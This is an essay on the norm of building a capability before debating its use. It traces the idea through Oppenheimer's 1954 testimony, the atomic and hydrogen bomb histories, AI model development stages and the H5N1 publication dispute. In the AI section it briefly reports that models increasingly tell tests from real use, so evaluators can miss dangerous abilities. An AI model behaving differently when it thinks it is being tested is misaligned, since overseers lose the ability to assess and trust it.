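# Building first and deliberating afterwards as a norm of technical work

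## What the norm says and where it applies

The build-first norm is the rule or habit, in technical work, of achieving a capability before debating its use. Its best-known statement comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. He made it on 13 April 1954, in sworn testimony before a board of the Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency then in charge of nuclear weapons. The same sequence occurs in biology, where researchers have altered viruses and then argued about publishing the results, and in artificial intelligence, where companies train a model before deciding who may use it.

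The board was judging whether Oppenheimer could be trusted with secrets. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing. The Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in December 2022. One of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and so slowed its development.

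On 13 April Oppenheimer's own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was questioning him about his work as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Commission. In October 1949 the committee had recommended against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. By early 1951 physicists had a far better design, and Oppenheimer told the board he found it hard to imagine the committee taking the same tone in 1949 had it known what it knew by 1951. He explained that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and that the argument about what to do with it comes "only after you have had your technical success" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged edition of the transcript). He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making and which was debated only once it existed. He also warned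 the board that some of his colleagues might not agree with him about 1949.

Oppenheimer's accusers in 1954 thought he had shown too many scruples about a weapon. In the sentence, Oppenheimer was explaining why those scruples would have given way if the design had been better, although people often quote it as a defense of having built the atomic bomb. It is weak evidence of how scientists in general behave, because it is the recollection of a man whose career was at stake, about what a committee would have done in circumstances it never faced.

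### Three claims in one sentence

Oppenheimer's sentence literally describes what scientists do, but many readers also take it to mean that scientists may do it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, argues that Oppenheimer was partly trying to deflect moral criticism, so he must have meant that going ahead is at least allowed. The setting makes that inference weaker than it looks, but other testimony supports the reading. On 16 April Oppenheimer went further than permission, telling the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, that once he saw how to make a hydrogen bomb it was clear that one "had to at least make the thing".

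The remaining claim is that the later argument belongs partly or wholly to somebody other than the maker. This is not explicit in the famous sentence, where the same "you" builds and then argues. It emerges in the cross-examination of 16 April, when the lawyer Roger Robb pressed Oppenheimer about the bombing of Hiroshima. Oppenheimer answered, "I was not in a policymaking position at Los Alamos," and added that he would have done anything asked of him there if he had thought it technically feasible. Even so, he had not left the argument entirely to others, because he had helped to choose the target and had set out for the Secretary of War the scientists' arguments for and against dropping the bomb.

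Wedding photographs show how far these claims can come apart. Taking a picture is like building, and posting it online is like use.

- **Only the description holds.** The couple have asked for no phones, but the guests photograph everything anyway, and each guest decides afterwards what to post.
- **Only the permission holds.** The couple welcome photographs from anyone, but the guests are tactful people who make up their own minds about posting before they lift a phone.
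- **Only the handover holds.** The guests must settle with the couple what a picture is for before they take it. They do so, and the couple alone decide what goes online.

The claims also need different evidence. Letters, minutes and surveys bear on the description, but they cannot establish the permission, which needs a moral argument. The handover needs a moral argument too, but it also depends on whether anybody is in fact ready to take over the decision.

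### Capability, use and responsibility

A capability is the power to do something, whether or not anyone uses it. Working weapon designs and trained AI models are examples. A use decision determines who, if anyone, will use an existing capability and for what purpose. Writers on AI tend to use the narrower term "deployment decision". In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), deployment decisions concern whether, how and under what conditions a developer releases a system or makes it available. Use decisions also include a company's choice to use a model internally without releasing it.

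A division of moral labor is an arrangement that gives different moral responsibilities to different people or bodies. One of Douglas's examples is the lawyer who fights for a client and leaves it to the legal system to see that verdicts are generally just. In technical work the usual version gives making to scientists or engineers and use to governments. Part of what changes hands is the use assessment, Douglas's name for working out the likely uses of a result and judging, partly on that basis, whether to go ahead. (Scientific isolationism is his term for the view that scientific decisions may be made without any such moral appraisal.)

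Engineers who follow the build-first norm often leave decisions about use to others, but neither practice requires the other. An inventor who works alone can build a device and then decide for herself what to do with it. A government can decide how it will use a bridge or a missile before it hires any engineers, and the engineers can leave that decision to the government.

The norm makes sense only where there is a gap between having a capability and using it. Gray asked Oppenheimer whether he drew a sharp line between developing a weapon and committing to use it. Oppenheimer replied that "there is a sharp distinction but in fact we have not made it". He said his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had grown strong when it became clear to him that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. If that is true of an institution, its promise to debate use later is worth little, because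 building a capability largely settles whether it will be used.

### After which success?

"Technical success" can mean at least four things, and the norm is mild or drastic depending on which.

Technical success can mean the success of an idea. Oppenheimer later said the 1951 program was technically so sweet that nobody could argue about it, yet in early 1951 nobody had exploded a bomb of the new design. The physics had succeeded only on paper. A debate that starts at this point comes before anyone has built much, and it can still settle whether to build at all.

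Building can mean that an organization has committed money and people. Oppenheimer's definition of a "crash program", which he gave to the board, fits this sense. In such a program, one builds the plant, buys the equipment and promises to make the weapon whatever further study may show, and one stops weighing alternatives because that takes time. Part of the money and effort then becomes a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. The commitment also uses up option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

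The most natural meaning is the first working test. The 1949 committee believed that nobody would know whether they had a hydrogen bomb until they had built and tested one. A test removes that doubt, possibly for rivals too. Oppenheimer believed that the Soviets had given their own bomb a far higher priority because of the American success with the atomic bomb and the publicity and espionage that followed, though he said he knew too little about what they had been doing since.

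Finally, success can mean first use. The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August. Anyone who had put off the whole argument until the bomb worked would have had three weeks for it before the bomb was used, and after that could argue only about later bombs.

### How a company makes an AI model

In AI there are more steps, and the boundaries between them are less distinct. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, lists the stages and says that they overlap in practice and that different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

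When a company plans and buys computing power, it decides roughly how large a model it wants and secures the specialized chips to make it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the contracts can extend far beyond any one model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite a press estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with much of the commitment years ahead. Some of that capacity will serve customers of existing models, but some will presumably train models that nobody has yet designed. The decision at this stage is whether to seek the capability at all, and how fast.

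To prepare training data, staff and contractors collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. They can also remove dangerous knowledge. A company can therefore make decisions about the model's use at this stage, though this is easy to overlook. If it expects people to misuse some ability, it can try to keep the model from acquiring it.

A **training run** is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially extends its abilities. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal parts influence one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little refinement. The company can decide not to start a run,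 to train a smaller model, or to stop partway.

Developers then train the base model further. They may train it on specialized material, such as a large collection of X-ray images, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage and from giving models more computing power when they are used. Because capability can keep growing after pre-training ends, a company that waits until the model is "finished" to debate its use has no obvious day to start.

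Developers alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specification. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a policy that states which of these abilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Test results are the most direct information anyone has for deciding how a model should be used, but they have become harder to trust. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

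**Internal deployment** is the use of a trained model inside the company that made it, before or without release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define it by task. They count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if outsiders can use the same model. Their definition suits a regulator concerned with what a model can access, while the narrower one suits a question about the order of events. Under either definition, internal use is more than a test before release because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the models that staff use may have fewer safeguards than the public versions, comply with any request, and be able to launch training runs themselves.

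Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Developers usually first combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. They can then offer it to chosen partners or paying users, in which case they can still monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, in which case they cannot recall copies that people have already made.

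Release is the step that most resembles an ordinary decision about use, and the one that outsiders see. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and argue that earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make release inevitable. They do not measure how often that happens, and a company can still hold back a finished model. But they seem right to focus on the earlier decisions, since a debate that starts at release starts late, after those decisions have been made.

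The four meanings of success fall at different steps for a bomb and for a model.

| Success means | For a bomb | For an AI model | What a debate can still settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | A design that should work | A training method that works on a small scale | Whether to build |
| The commitment | Plant, equipment and staff | Contracts for chips, then the start of a training run | Whether to stop and accept the loss |
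| The first working test | A test explosion | Test results from the trained model | Whether to use it, and how |
| First use | An attack | Work inside the company | Whether to continue, and who else gets access |

The lower two rows come in a fixed order for a bomb, but not necessarily for a model. People at Anthropic and OpenAI were using the capability while they were still building it. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, the company's programming system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

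## When scientists debated the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Letters, minutes and petitions from the time show that Oppenheimer was nearly right about the lack of opposition to making the atomic bomb, but less accurate about when the debate over its use began. Some scientists were arguing about how to use the bomb before anyone had tested it, and senior officials had settled on using it even earlier. Scientists argued about whether to build the hydrogen bomb, however, for years before anyone knew how.

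### Building the atomic bomb

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history based on government files and the papers of many of the physicists involved, found that almost no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat in May 1945. Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, began to raise questions only shortly before Hiroshima, and even then few opposed using it on Japan. The main debate came after Japan surrendered.

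Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, gave the board a similar account on 19 April 1954. In Polenberg's edition of the transcript, Bethe says that he and his colleagues gave no thought to "the moral implications" until the United States had bombed Japan. According to an article in CERN Courier, Richard Feynman, who also worked on the bomb, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined the project.

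The same article names an exception, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later received the Nobel Peace Prize. Rotblat had joined the project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he left Los Alamos late in 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up their own attempt. He left because he had lost his reason for building the bomb, not because the American design had changed, and he did not wait for a test. Germany's surrender a few months later gave his colleagues much the same reason to reconsider, but the work continued.

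In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research for the government, wrote to the Secretary of War about the bomb's future and the need for some international arrangement. Galison and Bernstein report that Bush and Conant hid their fears of an arms race from the project's scientists. Neither man was proposing to stop, and in May 1945 Conant wanted the government to give equal priority to pursuing still larger bombs and to creating an international commission on armaments.

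### Arguing about use before the test

The Interim Committee advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy. On 1 June 1945, more than six weeks before the first test, it concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group led by the physicist James Franck then formed a committee on the bomb's use and finished its report on 11 June.

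The Franck Report made a largely strategic argument. It predicted that other countries would have atomic bombs within ten years, and that the United States would then be especially exposed because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities. It argued that the country's safety would depend on an international agreement, which a surprise attack on Japan would make harder to reach. The report proposed that the government first reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. It did not propose leaving the bomb unfinished, and a demonstration would have required a working one.

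Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide told him, falsely, that the Secretary of War was out of town, so he gave it to an assistant. Compton had attached a note complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. On 16 June the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The panel believed no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, according to the Department of Energy.

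Leo Szilard, a physicist who had pressed the American government to start work on the bomb in 1939, then tried to reach the president. The version of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs altogether in that phase of the war. In Chicago, 59 people signed it. Szilard sent it to colleagues at other laboratories with a letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, explaining that the petition rested on moral considerations alone. He thought the chance of influencing events might be small, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go on record.

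Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. It is dated 17 July, the day after the first test, but does not mention a test. Compton passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves kept it until August, and it never reached Truman or the Secretary of War, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

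Compton also had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes on five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
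| Give a demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep its development as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nearly three quarters of those who voted wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the bomb. But 87 percent chose an option that allowed full military use in the end. The most popular answer is hard to interpret, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from a harmless display to an attack on a naval base. None of the options was to stop work on the bomb. The sample was also informal. Section chiefs showed the questions to some of their staff, and Daniels estimated that about two thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled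 had voted.

The poll's date is uncertain. Daniels wrote that the vote took place on Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, since the Interim Committee (1945) dated the notes of its meeting "Thursday, 19 July 1945". If Daniels was wrong only about the weekday, the scientists voted two days after the test. The bookseller and blogger Ptak (2008) places the poll before the test, which would fit Thursday, 12 July.

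The Chicago scientists debated the bomb's use long after the government had committed itself to building it, but mostly before anyone knew that it worked. This does not exactly match Oppenheimer's sequence, in which debate follows technical success. The officials match it even less, since they decided on 1 June to use the bomb without waiting for a test. A scientist who strictly followed the build-first norm would have entered the debate after officials had made that decision.

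According to CERN Courier, the argument started in Chicago because the laboratory there had largely solved its own problems and the pace of work was less intense than at Los Alamos. If that is right, Oppenheimer's description may fit individual laboratories better than the whole project, since the Chicago scientists began to argue when their own part of the job was nearly done.

The lack of earlier protest is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because some people may have had doubts they never wrote down. Secrecy rules kept scientists from talking freely even to one another, and the army did not welcome dissent. In a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves, looking for ways to act against Szilard, approached Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard.

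### The hydrogen bomb before 1949

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists at first called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in light nuclei such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the size of the explosion has no natural upper limit. Physicists discussed the idea from 1942. Galison and Bernstein found that none of the Los Alamos scientists expressed moral doubts about it during the war, and in June 1945 the Scientific Panel put the hydrogen bomb first among the developments it recommended.

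The panel changed its mind within weeks of Hiroshima. On 17 August its members told the Secretary of War that the technical prospects for the Super were "quite favorable". In late September they advised against building it. Compton explained that they "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster the weapon would cause. He thought the government might reconsider in ten years, when an international authority might exist to develop the weapon safely. This episode counts against Oppenheimer's sentence as a general description of scientists, because he helped reject on moral grounds a weapon he thought would probably work.

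Others wanted to find out what the weapon could do before debating it. Edward Teller, the physicist most devoted to the Super, told Fermi in October 1945 that moral opposition was "a fallacy", since Americans could delay such a weapon but not prevent it. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, argued that people had to know how terrible the weapon could be, and that only building something could finally settle whether it was feasible. He also expected a thorough test to do more than any manifesto to convince people of the need for international cooperation. Bradbury's reasoning is a serious argument for the build-first norm, because it treats the built weapon as evidence that the later debate needs.

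In early 1947, after the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, Fermi urged the new Atomic Energy Commission to resume work on the Super. Oppenheimer resisted weakly and then went along. The work was slow. By Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of about eleven months. The project drew little moral protest in these years, although nobody had a good design.

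### What the General Advisory Committee advised in October 1949

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, on the scale of the one that had produced the atomic bomb. Teller and Lawrence campaigned for it too. Before deciding whether to build a Super, the Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, among other questions, whether the United States would clearly use one if it had one.

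Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. At first Fermi took a position close to the build-first norm. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, Fermi thought one must "explore it and do it", and that this left open whether anyone should use it. By the next day he had signed a statement against starting at all. Oppenheimer had also changed his mind, which he later credited to Conant's firm opposition. On 21 October he had written to Conant, now a fellow member, that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon.

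In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Although only a full test could show whether a given design worked, its members thought an imaginative and concerted attack had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Two groups of members explained their positions in annexes.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex. They wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the weapon, mainly because they thought the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. A Super would be so large that using it meant deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They feared radioactivity spread by even a few explosions. They also thought owning such a weapon would turn world opinion against the United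 States.

The majority answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build a Super anyway. They wrote that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets attacked with a Super, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within a decade. By holding back, they argued, the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war.

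Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. Their moral language was, if anything, stronger. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said it would be wrong on fundamental ethical principles to begin developing it. But they made renunciation depend on other countries, proposing that the United States invite all nations to pledge not to develop such weapons. Even without inspections, they argued, other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and American atomic bombs would provide the means to retaliate.

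Oppenheimer told the board in 1954 that the members had objected because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought it impossible to make. The "better than even" estimate supports him. Still, the members did not entirely separate their technical and moral reasons. In their joint report, they said their views stemmed largely from the technical nature of the Super, and they doubted that it would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs. In December 1949, Lee DuBridge, another member, calculated that the resources used for each Super could have produced eight atomic bombs.

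Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, rejected the moral distinction between the Super and atomic bombs. He asked Truman what difference it made whether one Super or 143 atomic bombs scorched a thousand square miles. DuBridge replied that one could object to the Super without calling atomic bombs moral. If the country's moral position was already bad, he argued, it should not make that position worse. Galison and Bernstein criticize the advisory committee for a different reason. Its members had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and never explained why the weapon had become unacceptable just as others demanded a fast program.

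### Truman's orders and the new design

The Commission was divided, and its members told Truman in a November memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see how setting an example would persuade such an adversary to disarm.

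On 31 January 1950 a special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted to add that the president was putting off any decision to produce the weapon, but he gave way when the Secretary of Defense objected. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. He told the public that work on the bomb would continue and ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval.

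Less than six weeks later, on 10 March, Truman also secretly approved preparations to produce the hydrogen bomb, before scientists knew whether they could make it work. The news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union helped push him to this decision. Galison and Bernstein conclude that he had virtually committed the country to mass production if the bomb proved possible.

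Some physicists kept arguing in public, now partly about the bomb's use. In February 1950 Bethe and eleven others asked the United States to pledge not to use hydrogen bombs first. Bethe also told Bradbury that developing the weapon was morally wrong and that he would not work on it. Open opposition began to fade after war broke out in Korea that June, while the technical prospects were still poor. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction would die out. The estimated need for tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that reactors had to make, kept growing.

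On 9 March 1951 Teller and Ulam issued a secret report that proposed using an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a high density. Earlier designs had relied on the bomb's heat to ignite the fuel. Teller saw that radiation from the atomic bomb could do the compressing. Bethe later described these as two separate discoveries: that high density was useful and that radiation could produce it. By 4 April Teller had a new type of bomb on paper, and the worst obstacles were gone.

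Oppenheimer hosted a meeting in Princeton on 16–18 June 1951 to assess the program. Teller was not on the list of speakers but insisted on presenting the idea, and he later said that Oppenheimer had warmly supported it. Oppenheimer called this design "technically sweet" in 1954. The committee was more reserved in its minutes of October 1951, which describe "a certainly interesting, possibly encouraging line of attack" and suggest that the idea had not ended all argument.

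The argument started again before the first hydrogen bomb test. In 1952 Oppenheimer and Bush served on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the test and win a ban on all such tests. They argued that the weapon could not be developed without tests and that the country would be safer if nobody conducted any. They found no support in Washington. Truman wanted only a short delay, to keep the test out of the presidential election, and his advisers concluded that even this would be too wasteful. The first full-scale device exploded in the Pacific that autumn.

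The larger public argument did come after the hydrogen bomb had been shown to work. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific exploded with nearly twice the expected force, and its fallout made Japanese fishermen ill and killed one. Compton, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, asked the White House to halt testing. President Eisenhower considered proposing a pause to the Soviets, but on 23 June his advisers, including Strauss, persuaded him not to.

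### Why the committee stopped raising the ethical questions

Oppenheimer testified that the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb "never again mentioned" the moral, ethical and political issues in the annexes, and that its members never again questioned the basic decisions. This is not quite accurate. The committee repeated its position when it met in early December 1949, and the majority endorsed a memorandum stating that there was no compelling reason to undertake super bombs. The silence he described must have begun later, most likely after Truman's order of 31 January 1950.

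Teller and Ulam did not produce their design until more than thirteen months after that order, and in between the bomb looked less and less practical. If the committee had stopped raising ethical questions before then, the elegance of the new design cannot have been the reason.

Truman's order explains the timing much better. It overruled a committee of government advisers, whose remaining job was to advise on how to carry out the policy. When Lilienthal brought them the news, the meeting felt to him like a funeral party. Some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay. The members were also forbidden to discuss the subject in public.

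But the order explains only what the members wrote, and they may have kept their moral objections while changing how they argued. Strauss suspected this, and in February 1951 he complained that people who had once opposed the Super on moral grounds were now seizing on scientific difficulties. A panel chaired by Oppenheimer had just reported that the hydrogen bomb was at best a long-range project and that Los Alamos should concentrate on atomic bombs. The technical difficulties were real, so the report does not prove Strauss right, but it shows how hard it is to tell from official papers whether a moral argument has ended.

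The prospect of a Soviet hydrogen bomb best explains why some opponents joined the work in 1951. Bethe had always said he might help if the Soviets seemed likely to get the weapon first. Once the new design made the bomb look feasible, he judged that the United States was in a race it had to win. Oppenheimer similarly told the board that if the 1949 committee had had the later technical knowledge, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon from the enemy.

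The majority in 1949 had relied partly on doubts that the Soviets could build the bomb soon. A working design weakens that premise, so it can change a person's mind even if they don't find the physics beautiful. This effect is different from the one in Oppenheimer's famous sentence.

Elegance probably played some part. Galison and Bernstein say that the new design was attractive in itself to some physicists, and they call it the real turning point for most of the scientists. But Conant, a signatory of the majority annex and the strongest opponent in 1949, saw the technically sweet design and still disliked the weapon. On the day he left the committee in June 1952, a year after the Princeton meeting, he wrote in his diary that the whole affair was "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

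### What the testimony can prove

Oppenheimer had strong reasons to describe these events as he did. One charge was that he had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after the president decided to build it, so it helped him to say that the committee had dropped the moral issues and to suggest that better physics would have changed its advice. He was also under great strain. Polenberg writes that the FBI was tapping his telephone and tracking his mail while the board considered his case.

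Some of Oppenheimer's testimony is more credible because it did not help him. He told the board that the committee's members disliked the hydrogen bomb, which was close to what his accusers alleged, when he could have said they simply thought it would not work. The 1949 annexes support his account. The transcript shows what he was willing to say under oath in 1954, but it is poor evidence of why the committee's members fell silent.

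The government published the transcript of the Oppenheimer hearing in 1954 with secret passages removed. Sixty years later the Department of Energy released the full text, with the deleted material identifiable. Small errors remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* cites a passage in which Oppenheimer seems to say that one can't make "an anomalous rise twice". According to the writer Philip Stern, he had said "an omelet".

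Galison and Bernstein argue that historians who relied too heavily on the transcript of Oppenheimer's hearing came to see two fixed camps, one for the hydrogen bomb and one against it. The hearing encouraged that view because all eight witnesses against him had supported the bomb in 1949. Earlier documents show that most of the leading figures changed their minds, some of them several times.

| | Before Hiroshima | Late 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | Winter of 1949–50 | Later |
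|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Supported the 1951 design, then tried to prevent the first test |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if others also held back | Worked on it |
| Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to testing in 1954 |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
| Bethe | No recorded opposition | No recorded opposition | No recorded opposition | Against | Joined the work |
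| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

Galison and Bernstein connect these changes mainly to political events: the bombing of Hiroshima, the failure of international control, the Soviet atomic test and the Korean War. The Teller–Ulam design is the only technical breakthrough among the turning points they identify.

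## Biology experiments debated after they had worked

The physicists worked in secret for a government that wanted a weapon. Biologists who study dangerous microbes usually hope to prevent disease and expect to publish, so their disputes help show whether the build-first norm extends beyond weapons work. The public argument over H5N1 bird flu began only after researchers had successfully altered the virus. With recombinant DNA in 1974 and mirror bacteria in 2024, biologists were quicker to call on one another to hold back.

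### How the H5N1 dispute unfolded

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had rarely infected people by 2012. Anthony Fauci, who headed the government institute that paid for the disputed research, told the US Senate in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) that there had been about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, nearly 60 percent of them fatal. Almost all of these people had caught the virus from birds. Scientists feared that it might evolve to spread easily from person to person, but they did not know whether it could.

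In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked a panel to set priorities for bird flu research, and it called for experiments on how the virus might start to spread between people. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in Nature in May 2012, the NIH soon funded several such projects. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a panel member, recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

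Another expert panel had raised those concerns in 2004, when it listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. The H5N1 projects fitted at least two of them. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended guidelines to help scientists report such risks at the earliest stage of a project. Scientists resisted the extra procedures, and the recommendation had little effect.

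People deliberated before the experiments, but about a limited set of questions. Fauci told the Senate that reviewers judge every proposal for scientific merit and relevance to public health, and that inspectors had visited both laboratories several times. His staff referred the work to the NSABB after learning the results from the finished manuscripts.

Fouchier presented his results at a meeting in Malta in September 2011. He and Kawaoka had each produced an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. NSABB members began receiving copies in October, with instructions to destroy them after review.

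On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. It had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a member, was at first uneasy about withholding information but came to think the work was too easy to copy. In a joint article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members compared biologists' position to that of physicists in the 1940s.

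On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and on any work with H5N1 viruses that already did. The group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who already had their results. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, relays a report that the organizers modeled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s.

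The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They favored eventually publishing both papers in full, and advised continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. The NIH then asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of the papers.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that the benefits would come slowly. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in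 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The pause lasted much longer than 60 days. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that waiting for every country to decide was unreasonable. Forty researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Fouchier expected to restart part of his work within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for new American funding rules. Douglas later used the episode to argue that restraint by individual scientists matters.

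### What people could still decide

Once the altered viruses existed, it was too late to decide whether to obtain the result, but people could still decide what to publish, what to do with the viruses and whether to allow more experiments of the same kind.

Even on publication, the board had fewer options than it seemed to have in November. The Geneva participants pointed out that both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out whatever the journals removed. In March the director of the NIH told the board that export rules and freedom-of-information laws would prevent the government from quickly setting up a system to share the details selectively. This left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Nobody could keep the experiments' success secret either, since Fouchier had announced it in Malta and the board itself wanted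 the main finding published.

Michael Osterholm, a member who worried about publishing the details, kept reminding his colleagues that "you can't unring a bell". He was talking about publication, but the experiments could not be undone either, because destroying the viruses would have left the knowledge of how to make them. The Geneva group discussed destroying them but saw no purpose in it, given their value for research.

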